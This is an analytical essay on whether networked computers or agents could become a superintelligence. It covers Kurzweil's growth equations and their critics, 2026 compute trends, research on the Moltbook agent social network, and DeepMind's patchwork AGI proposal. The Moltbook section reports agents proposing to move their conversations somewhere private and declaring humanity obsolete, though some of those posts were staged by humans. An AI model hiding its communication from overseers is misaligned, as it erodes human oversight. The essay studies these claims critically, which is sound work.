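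Later researchers have questioned how well a single factor fits such results. If the finding holds, it supports Heylighen's view that how the parts interact can matter more than how good each one is. But the study compared only small groups, so it gives no reason to think that collective intelligence keeps rising as a group grows to a thousand people or a billion. A network superintelligence would need something like that.

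### Search engines and language models

The web never adopted the learning links. They would have required changing the rules by which browsers and servers communicate, so that a server could learn which page a reader had visited two steps earlier. Website owners would also have had to let strangers' behaviour add links to their pages, possibly including links to competitors.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, found a way to use people's judgement without asking website owners for anything. Their program copied the web and counted the links to each page, giving more weight to links from pages that had many links to them. People had made those links for their own readers, but together the links turned out to be a good guide to which pages were worth finding. In 2005 Kelly described Google as turning the link and traffic patterns from two billion searches a month into an "organizing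 intelligence". The knowledge did come from the crowd, but the links existed before Google and produced no ranking until engineers wrote a program to count them and paid for the computers to run it.

Language models took much more from the web. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected about eight million pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts that earned at least three points from other users. These people had been selecting text for a machine to learn from, as Kelly said they would, though they thought they were just recommending things to read. During training, a model predicts the next piece of text and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the author wrote. Bollen and Heylighen had said in 1996 that the web lacked this kind of error correction. Error correction doesn't remove Lanier's objection, because the model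 can also learn to predict mistakes that enough people write down.

Two of Heylighen and Bollen's judgements have held up well. They thought AI had failed partly because nobody could type in enough common sense, and that millions of people adding to the web would solve the problem. They also preferred loose networks of association to precise logical rules. But they expected the web itself to do the learning, and engineers instead copied its text into data centres and trained separate machines on it.

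## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil tried to derive the growth of computing, which Vinge and Kelly had mostly taken as given. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage produces better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. If he is right, the second step of the forecast depends little on politicians or investors, because the growth comes from technology itself.

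### The derivation

The essay has a short mathematical model in a sidebar. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets the same model out more clearly. It uses these quantities:

- V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a fixed amount of money.
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- t is time, and dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows.
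- c₁ and c₂ are constants.

Kurzweil makes two assumptions. Computers improve in proportion to what people know about building them, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers people use to acquire it, so dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and therefore W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth, like money at compound interest. If W₀ is 1 and c₁c₂ is 0.2 a year, knowledge doubles about every three and a half years.

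Kurzweil then adds N, the amount of money people spend on computing, and assumes that it also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t), where c₃ is the spending at the start and c₄ its growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the number of computers as well as their power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

where exp[x] means e to the power x. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate is itself growing exponentially. (The formula printed in 2001 simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower and doesn't solve his equation. The 2005 version has the right form.)

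The result depends on how strongly knowledge speeds up its own growth. If progress rises only with the square root of knowledge, people must know four times as much to progress twice as fast. Then dW/dt = c√W, so W = (√W₀ + ct/2)², which grows quadratically with time. Every model in the table starts with W₀ = 1 and the same initial growth of 0.2 a year. In the last column, spending grows by about 5 per cent a year.

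| Years | Square-root model | Kurzweil's model, constant spending | Kurzweil's model, growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 | 55 | 970 |
| 50 | 36 | 22,000 | 27 billion billion |

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews a general form of the equation, in which progress is proportional to W raised to some power. A power below 1 gives growth like that of the square-root model, and a power of 1 gives exponential growth. Any power above 1 makes knowledge infinite in a finite time. With the same starting numbers and a power of 2, knowledge becomes infinite after five years.

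Early observations would hardly help anyone choose between these models. After one year, the three in the table give 1.21, 1.22 and 1.23, and the one that goes to infinity gives 1.25.

Kurzweil defends his choice as cautious. He argues that innovations often multiply one another's effects. For example, a better type of circuit and a better way of queuing instructions each multiply a computer's speed, and a designer can use both. But this shows only that improvements combine well once somebody has found them, and the next one may take much longer to find. The Princeton CITP series that answered Kelly also considers machine design, and suggests that it may have diminishing returns like those in chess, where extra computing power adds less and less skill. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, its growth is barely faster than linear.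 CITP's writer thinks this is very plausible for machine design but admits that nobody knows.

The spending term, N, is a bigger problem for the forecast. Kurzweil's law says that a technology attracts more resources because it has become more effective, but in his equations N grows over time regardless of what computers can do. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this, and points out that if better knowledge did increase the resources, the model would go to infinity. Kurzweil rejects infinite knowledge because matter and energy appear to be finite. He therefore has to assume that budgets, which someone must approve every year, will grow exponentially, and that is a large part of what the second step has to establish.

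### Forty-nine machines on a chart

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each provided per thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the speed by the same amount, and steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. His points curved upwards instead. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year.

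The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 census, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he argued that the overall trend would continue because each technology improves until it nears its limit and a new one then replaces it. He thought the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

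The choice of machines could affect the result, because famous computers tend to be the ones that advanced the field. The score of an early calculator also depends on how fast one assumes its operator worked. Sandberg raises a similar worry about attempts to date history's "paradigm shifts". Recent events seem more dramatic and are better recorded, and people can easily choose points that fit, knowingly or not. In an example he gives, the physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points from the history of the universe and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway through and would slow down. But Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

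The computer chart is better than that, since a calculation per second is a definite unit. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises from about one calculation a day per thousand dollars in 1900 to about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Leaving out machines that don't fit the trend could not produce a rise that large. The evidence for the bend in the curve is weaker, because it depends on small differences in slope between periods with few machines. Without the bend, the data show exponential growth but not double exponential growth.

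His projection also changes units. From 2000 onwards, its unit is the simpler calculation that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimated that this change was equivalent to about six years of progress.

### Extrapolation and the industry's road map

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology in general is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less change, mainly the information age and better contraception.

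His list is as selective as Kurzweil's chart, and a reader could easily draw up a longer one for the years since 1956. His second argument doesn't depend on the list. Even if progress had accelerated, he writes, predicting the singularity would still mean extending an existing pattern, and a pattern doesn't guarantee that its causes will last. His example is devices that let people send signals directly from the brain to a computer. They sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. If that twentyfold gain had repeated every four years, they would have reached 320,000 bits a minute by 2018. But the user has to concentrate hard to send each bit, and a faster computer doesn't make that easier.

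Nordmann also explains that Moore's law had held up so well because chip manufacturers adopted it as their road map and spent enormous sums to keep up with it. The law therefore helped bring about the growth it described. Kurzweil quotes a version of this view from Randy Isaac, a head of research at IBM, who thought the law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replies that something deeper must be at work because the trend is much older than the chip industry. His reply is fair up to a point, since no road map connected the census machines of 1890 with the vacuum tube. But buyers wanted faster machines throughout, and armies and weapons laboratories paid for several of the most important ones. A road map also can't make a target physically possible, though the one chip makers set themselves turned out to be, and they paid for the work of reaching it.

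### S-shaped curves and the speed of aircraft

Modis, who had disagreed with Kurzweil about the list of turning points, thinks that nothing grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. Growth is proportional to the amount of growth already achieved and also to the amount still possible. The result is an S-shaped curve:

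X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where X is the quantity that is growing, M its ceiling, t₀ the moment when it is halfway there, and α the steepness of the rise. Early on, the S-curve and an exponential are almost identical. When the S-curve has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential stands at 11.1. When it has reached 50 per cent, the exponential is at 100.

Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve and that a growing rabbit population runs out of food. But he thinks an evolving technology feeds on its own growing order and on human ingenuity, which are relatively unlimited. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually forms one large S-curve, which also has a ceiling. His example is Italian railways, which spread in three waves within a single larger process.

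Aircraft speeds suggest that both of them are partly right. Record speeds rose from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to 440 miles an hour in the mid-1930s. Time magazine then reported that a government researcher had found that speeds could not rise beyond 575 miles an hour with the wing designs of the day. A jet passed that speed in 1945, as Kurzweil would expect, because a new technology had replaced an old one. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, and then by 129 a year until 1965.

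At that pace it would now be about 10,000 miles an hour. But the record of 2,193 miles an hour, set on 28 July 1976, still stands fifty years later (Woolen, *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*). Ammous (2017) adds in *Slowdown* that airliners now take longer over their routes than they used to, and that civilians can no longer fly faster than sound. Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane had flown at more than twice the jet record in 1967, but airlines had no use for it. Passengers preferred cheap flights to fast ones, and aircraft became cheaper and safer instead. *Plateau of Progress*, on Kelly's blog The Technium, reproduces a chart on which the top speed of human vehicles rose for two centuries at "a Kurzweilian rate" and then levelled off. Had the rise continued, vehicles would reach the speed of light by about 2060.

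Kurzweil claimed that his law applies to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and aircraft are a counterexample. A defender can say that an aeroplane has to push air aside, while information weighs almost nothing. That difference may well explain why progress in computing has lasted longer, but the forecast for computing must still rest on evidence about computing rather than on a general law.

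Modis has his own trouble predicting ceilings, because it is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve how high it will go. His curve for the world's population levels off below 10 billion when he fits it to the twentieth century, but at 1.75 trillion when he fits it to the past two thousand years. He acknowledges that the larger figure is uncertain, but a method that gives such different answers can't reliably predict when growth in computing will stop.

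He was right that growth in digital technology would meet limits, but he underestimated how far it would go first. He expected Moore's law to have less than a factor of eight left to run, followed by a lull of about twenty years. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at about 33 per cent of people, but about two-thirds of the world is now online.

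*Appendix L*, a historian's note on Kurzweil, argues against endless doubling by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles extremely fast until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. The note also tries to show that Kurzweil's view is absurd by supposing that each doubling of progress takes half as long as the last, so that within about 27 years a doubling takes eight hours. But that sequence belongs to the models in which progress goes to infinity, which Kurzweil had ruled out. The chain reaction is the better argument, though, like Modis's curves, it doesn't show when the doubling would stop.

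### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other industries and firms. In their account, exponential growth results from large increases in research effort, which make up for the falling productivity of research.

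Kurzweil's derivation depends on the assumption that knowledge makes further progress easier in exact proportion. In the square-root model knowledge helps much less, but the model can produce the same kind of curve if spending grows. If spending rises by 5 per cent a year, as in the last column of the table, the square-root model gives 5.3 after ten years, 20 after twenty and 546 after fifty, and its growth settles at 10 per cent a year. On a chart this would look like a law of exponential progress. If spending stopped rising, the growth would become quadratic again, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

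A straight line on a logarithmic chart could mean either that technology accelerates itself or that people keep spending more to offset diminishing returns. The 18-fold rise in researchers is strong evidence for the second explanation in the case of chips, at least since the 1970s.

*The Singularity is not coming* makes the broader claim that science as a whole has progressed at a roughly constant rate while the resources going into it grew exponentially. It argues that nobody understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. This sounds right but is hard to test, because there is no unit for understanding physics. Sandberg cites a more definite version, known as Rescher's law, in which the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the money invested.

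The best reply to Bloom and colleagues is that researchers need not be human. If programs could do the research, their number would grow with the supply of computing, and W would speed its own growth both by adding knowledge and by enlarging the workforce. In the square-root model, this raises the power of W from one-half to one and a half. Because that is above 1, W becomes infinite after ten years with the same starting numbers. Growth could therefore explode even if ideas were getting harder to find. But this requires programs to supply everything that research and manufacturing need, including factories, electricity and time for experiments. If any of those stays scarce, growth slows to the rate at which people can provide it.

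### Where the trend stands in 2026

Computing has continued to grow, and most of the recent excitement is about AI. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the computing used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch also combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on this index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, estimates a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

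The index shows that progress hasn't stalled, but not what kind of curve it follows, because the points have no natural size. Nobody can say whether the step from 150 to 165 is a larger gain in intelligence than the step from 135 to 150. The score goes up by a roughly constant number of points each year while computing multiplies. This resembles Vinge's half-joking law that usefulness grows with the logarithm of hardware power, but the comparison treats every point as an equal gain in intelligence.

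In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. Better chips and the use of more chips each contributed about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a single chip becomes about 17 times as powerful in six years. This again suggests that Modis called the end too early, although he was counting transistors, not measuring performance.

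The cost of the leading machines doubled every year, as did the electricity they needed. Over six years, those rates multiply performance by 256 and cost by 64, so the computing a dollar bought grew only about fourfold. It doubled roughly every three years, the pace Kurzweil reported for the decades before 1950. His fitted curve predicts about a ninetyfold rise over the same six years. His curve describes thousand-dollar computers rather than giant installations, and the price of an AI chip includes its maker's profit, but these differences can't easily explain so large a gap.

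So the double exponential has failed on Kurzweil's own measure, calculations per dollar. Total computing has still grown extremely fast because companies have been willing to pay for it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more than the 410 billion dollars they spent in 2025. These figures cover all capital spending, but data centres are the main reason for the rise.

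Kurzweil's supporters can fairly say that the trend has outlasted many predictions of its end. He predicted that Moore's law would slow and that computing would find another way to grow. Both happened, though the growth came from connecting huge numbers of silicon chips rather than from nanotubes. Trusting his chart in 2001 would have prepared someone better for 2026 than trusting Nordmann.

Critics can fairly say that the growth now depends heavily on N, the term that Kurzweil assumed. If spending by the four companies kept rising by 77 per cent a year, it would pass 4 trillion dollars in 2029. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if their trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will need two million chips, 200 billion dollars and nine gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies might manage that if their customers pay enough, but they are unlikely to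 manage many more doublings. The growth will then slow unless chips and methods improve much faster per dollar.

A careful economist might find the critics' reading the more convincing of the two, but it doesn't follow that a slowdown is close. Hughes's idea of momentum fits the evidence better than a law of evolution does, and momentum makes a sudden stop costly but not impossible.

### Why more computing is not yet a mind

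An exponential curve has no point at which something new must happen. The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* explains that wherever one stands on such a curve, the recent past looks steep and everything earlier looks flat. In 1800, someone drawing Kurzweil's chart of world events would have thought the singularity was about to arrive. Kurzweil (2006) answers in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he was thinking of a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which an outside observer has difficulty seeing, and never meant a point of infinite growth.

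He instead dates that boundary by estimating the brain's computing capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. He says even large errors in the estimate would move the date by only a few years, because growth is so fast. He is right if the growth continues, but this only addresses when hardware will be powerful enough.

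Kurzweil calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, since the machine's organisation and content matter too. He expected engineers to get these by scanning the brain in fine detail and copying its design. By about 2030, he thought, robots the size of blood cells would do the scanning from inside the brain's capillaries. This was a plan for building a particular machine, and he didn't expect the internet to become intelligent just by growing.

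His equations don't predict it either. They contain computing power, knowledge, spending and time, but no term for intelligence or for how the computers are connected. He includes networks only in a second derivation in the 2005 appendix, where he argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n × log(n). The value to each user therefore grows with the logarithm of the network's size. When a network grows from one billion users to two billion, its value to each of them rises by only about 3 per cent. The formula measures how useful a network is to people, so a telephone network could satisfy it without being able to think.

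The recent growth doesn't fill the gap. The machines that Pilz and colleagues studied contain many thousands of chips joined by very fast links, which are essential because no single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time. But each machine is a planned installation, usually on one site and under one owner, and its chips work together because engineers have given them parts of the same calculation. Epoch's index scores the models that this training produces. Its rise is good evidence that using more computing for training gives more capable models, but it leaves open whether connecting those models to one another would add anything.

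## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

In late January 2026 Matt Schlicht, the head of the company Octane AI, launched Moltbook, a website where very large numbers of language models could talk to one another. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but AI agents do the writing and voting, and humans are only supposed to watch.

Moltbook is a fairer test of the network forecast than the telegraph was, because every participant can process what it receives. If connecting enough capable parts is all it takes to produce a collective mind, some sign of one should have appeared there. The posts are public, so researchers could look for it. They have released so many copies of the data that *The Moltbook Files* (2026) includes a table comparing them.

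### How agents join, and how many did

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on its owner's computer and uses a model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to carry out tasks. To enrol an agent, the owner gives it a sign-up link. The agent installs a file of instructions and registers itself, and the owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X.

According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the instructions tell the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer that regularly wakes it to work through a list of routine jobs. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. It checks the feed, may comment or write a post, and then goes back to its other work.

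Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time it changed owners in March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. But registering an agent takes little effort. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports that the security researcher Gal Nagli registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. When Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled all of them, an average of 88 each.

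*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once by 6 October 2026, less than 7 per cent of 2.8 million. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch and has since fallen by more than 90 per cent. The site still receives about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents a day become active.

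### What people said about it

In Moltbook's first days, people shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about lobsters, declaring humanity obsolete and proposing to move their conversations somewhere private. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was among the most remarkable things he had seen and compared it to a science-fiction takeoff, but he did not say that a takeoff had begun. Soon afterwards he called the site "a dumpster fire".

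Others doubted that the agents had come up with any of this. CNBC reported that people seemed to be directing each post, and the programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could post as any agent. The site went offline and reset every agent's access key.

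Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research division. TechRadar judges that Meta's reasons had very little to do with agents becoming conscious.

### Who wrote the posts?

If people wrote the famous posts, those posts are not evidence of a machine mind. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate human influence from independent activity by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person tells to post will do so at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, and classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

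The data cover 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts the method requires. The method classified 15.3 per cent of these authors as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

The autonomous share is probably too low. Agents decide each time they wake whether to post, so an agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p will score about √(1 − p) on Li's measure. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even if no human ever interferes. The outage could distort the result even more. An agent that posts 21 times, exactly every four hours except for a two- or three-day outage in the middle, will score well above 1 and look human-influenced if the calculation includes that gap. In the four days from 7 February, when there was no outage, 39.3 per cent of authors looked autonomous.

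Li uses the same outage to check the method, and argues that agents with active human operators came back first. But Li also says that agents running on their heartbeat resumed before the operators did. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The paper also counts comments from 2 February, when the site was closed according to those times.

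Li then traced six themes from the headlines to the first agent that posted about each. The posts on consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency began with agents that posted irregularly. Hostility to humans began with an agent in the unclear group, but hostile posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of all posts after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping the theme going. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li could not determine where the talk about secret languages began.

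None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters, which is too few to be decisive. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous, there is a 51 per cent chance that four picked at random will include no autonomous ones (0.847⁴). Li also thinks the absurd humour of the religion's founding post, which advertised 63 remaining places for prophets, points to a human author, but language models can write such jokes too.

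The evidence of manipulation is much stronger. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments Li collected, almost all of them on 5 February, and when they commented on the same post they typically did so 12 seconds apart. So people certainly used Moltbook to create an impression of activity. De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify how autonomous the agents are, but they think there is too much activity for people to have directed every exchange, which is compatible with some of it being staged. Who wrote the posts also matters less for the network forecast than it seems to, because a thoughtful post about consciousness written by an agent shows only what one model can do, and evidence of a collective mind would have to come from what the agents did together.

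### Patterns that look human

De Marzo and colleagues have the largest dataset, with 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments spanning eight months. They set aside posts that spam programs had flooded, which made up less than 1% of posts but held about half of the stored comments.

What remained looked a lot like a human forum. Most posts got little attention, a few got an enormous amount, and a few communities received most of the posts. A discussion's growth rate relative to its size was roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, as it is on Twitter.

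Moltbook also differed from Reddit. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's reputation, and ruled them all out. A Moltbook discussion with a hundred times as many comments as another had a longest reply chain only about 1.6 times as long. The agents mostly replied to the original post and seldom to one another's comments.

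De Marzo and colleagues take the similarities as a hint that groups of agents may show the kind of complex behaviour seen in human groups. This is reasonable, but the similarities are very little evidence of intelligence, since Twitter has the same pattern of fading attention and nobody considers it a superintelligence.

Very simple rules can also produce such patterns. Suppose two posts have one comment each, and every new comment goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the comments so far. At 100 comments, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so the chance that one post has at least 90 is about one in five. This can happen even if the posts are identical and the commenters have read neither. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that similarly simple copying rules, each with one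 adjustable number, reproduce the same sort of lopsided distributions in another population of AI agents.

### Whether the agents affected one another

A network can do something its members can't only if what one member sends changes what another does. A telegram, for example, changed how many bales a cotton merchant shipped. Several studies looked for such effects on Moltbook, but none measured whether the agents together could solve problems that a single agent could not.

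In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average list for the whole site settled within days and then barely changed. Individual posts stayed as different from one another as before, so the agents were not converging on a few topics.

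The researchers next tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the high-scoring ones. The later posts were no closer, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

A similar test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been more similar than its earlier ones to the post it had commented on. On average the similarity didn't change, and a comparison with posts the agent had not commented on gave almost the same result.

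No lasting leaders appeared either. The researchers ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from popular agents, and the top few changed from day to day. They also published 45 posts asking for the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 got any reply, and only one got replies that named real accounts or posts. Those replies did not agree with each other.

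These are well-designed tests, but they measure what agents write about, and an agent can learn something without changing what it writes about. It could ask how to fix a fault in its owner's calendar, learn how from another agent, and still write its next 20 posts about philosophy. The tests also require agents that post a lot, and the data cover less than two weeks.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found more signs of influence. They followed 148,335 agents until the end of February and report that agents posted more after their most popular post than before. This need not contradict Li, Li and Zhou, since votes could affect how much an agent writes without affecting what it writes about. But a simpler explanation is that many agents probably had their most popular post soon after the launch, when the audience was largest. Most of their other posts would then come afterwards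 even if they ignored votes.

Their better evidence concerns spam. On 9 February, agents published more than 350,000 nearly identical posts to create units of a cryptocurrency. These made up 96 per cent of all posts that day. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in which other agents discussed the spam in ordinary language. In about a third of these, the agents complained about it, sometimes in communities that the spam had not reached. Some agents were evidently receiving information about the state of the site and responding to it sensibly.

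The agents complained about unwanted material but rarely used the site's downvote button. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote, and 97.3 per cent had no upvotes either. Votes can move a post up the feed, so Moltbook could in principle learn from use, as Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to do, but the agents hardly ever judged one another's comments.

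### Conversations that go nowhere

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts, collected over 40 days up to 9 March. The first comment on a post typically arrived within a minute, but 91.4 per cent of authors never came back to a discussion they had started. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply. A program trained to recognise arguments classified 64.6 per cent of comments as neither supporting nor disputing the post they were attached to.

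Other studies agree. Ning Li cites earlier research in which more than 93 per cent of comments went unanswered. When one agent commented on another's posts, the second reciprocated in 1.1 per cent of cases in Li's data, 2.9 per cent in that of Feng and colleagues and 3.3 per cent in that of Zerhoudi and colleagues. Li's figure is probably too low, because the study had only about an eighth of the comments and would have missed many of the replies, but the other two are still far below the 22 to 60 per cent that Zerhoudi and colleagues give for human platforms.

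Without replies, a group can't correct mistakes. If one agent proposes a solution, another points out an error, and the first never returns, the error stays unless a third agent reads both messages and puts them together, which seems to have been rare on Moltbook.

The agents did not divide up the work either. Owners can give an agent a description with interests and a personality, which might have produced specialists. But Feng and colleagues found that only 5.8 per cent of posts closely matched the description of the agent that wrote them, compared with the 5 per cent expected if descriptions were assigned at random. The figure for comments was somewhat higher, at 11 per cent.

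Moltbook's instruction file did change the agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the file in the 40 days. New limits on how often agents could post took effect at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step on the list that agents carry out at each heartbeat. After the company redesigned the list at the beginning of March, the number of posts per day halved. Thousands of agents changed what they were doing at about the same time because they were all following a new file from the same server, though an observer might have taken this for a collective decision.

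### How much one website can show

Moltbook is strong evidence against the simplest version of the forecast, in which a mind appears once enough capable parts are connected. It had tens of thousands of agents active at a time, each able to read, reason and write, and fast links between them. The agents posted a lot but conversed very little. Like the thermostats wired only to one another, they were connected but had no mechanism for forming a mind, the same gap that critics found in Vinge's paper.

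Moltbook is weaker evidence against more careful versions of the claim. Its agents had no shared task, so they had no reason to divide up work or check one another's answers. Agents working on a common task could use similar links very differently, just as some people who chat idly on an online forum might design an aeroplane together at work.

The agents also had little lasting memory. Li and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have their own memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists from one session to the next. This may depend on how the owner sets up the agent. An agent can't build on a conversation that it forgets when a session ends, so better memory might change the result without any change to the network.

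The agents probably didn't have much to teach one another, either. USENET was useful because its members had run into different problems. Ten thousand agents that run on a few models have mostly learned the same things, so if one doesn't know the answer, the others probably don't. They have different owners and see different files, but sharing what they learn from those would often reveal private information.

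Finally, every study of influence used data from before the middle of March 2026, so the results apply to the models of that time. More capable agents might decide to return to a discussion or keep notes on who was reliable. The data of De Marzo and colleagues run to October, by which time owners could have switched to newer models. The longest chain of replies in a discussion was typically only three comments over the whole period, even when the discussion was large.

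## The patchwork AGI proposal and tests of agent groups

Moltbook's agents had no common task and no way to divide one up. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a network of agents that would have both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could instead appear first in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

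The patchwork AGI proposal is the most specific current form of the network claim, but it is modest because a patchwork AGI would only have to match people, not greatly exceed them as a superintelligence would.

### How the patchwork would work

The proposal starts from the observation that present-day AI is uneven. The same model can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers also give agents different tools and add control programs that guide how the model does a job. A control program that improves an agent's work in one field may make it worse in others, so agents become specialists. Cost also encourages specialization, because the best general models are too expensive for most jobs and businesses often buy cheaper ones that are good enough.

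An agent that can't do a job well can hand it to a better-qualified agent, split it into parts that others can manage, or buy the missing skill in a market for agents' services. To do any of this, agents have to find one another and exchange requests in a form both sides can use. Companies have published standards for this, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. If these standards make delegation easy, each new specialist extends the range of jobs the network can finish, until it can do whatever people routinely do.

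Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better orchestrator, an agent that divides up jobs and assigns the parts. The sudden route resembles Bostrom's network with one missing ingredient, except that an orchestrator is useless without other agents to direct.

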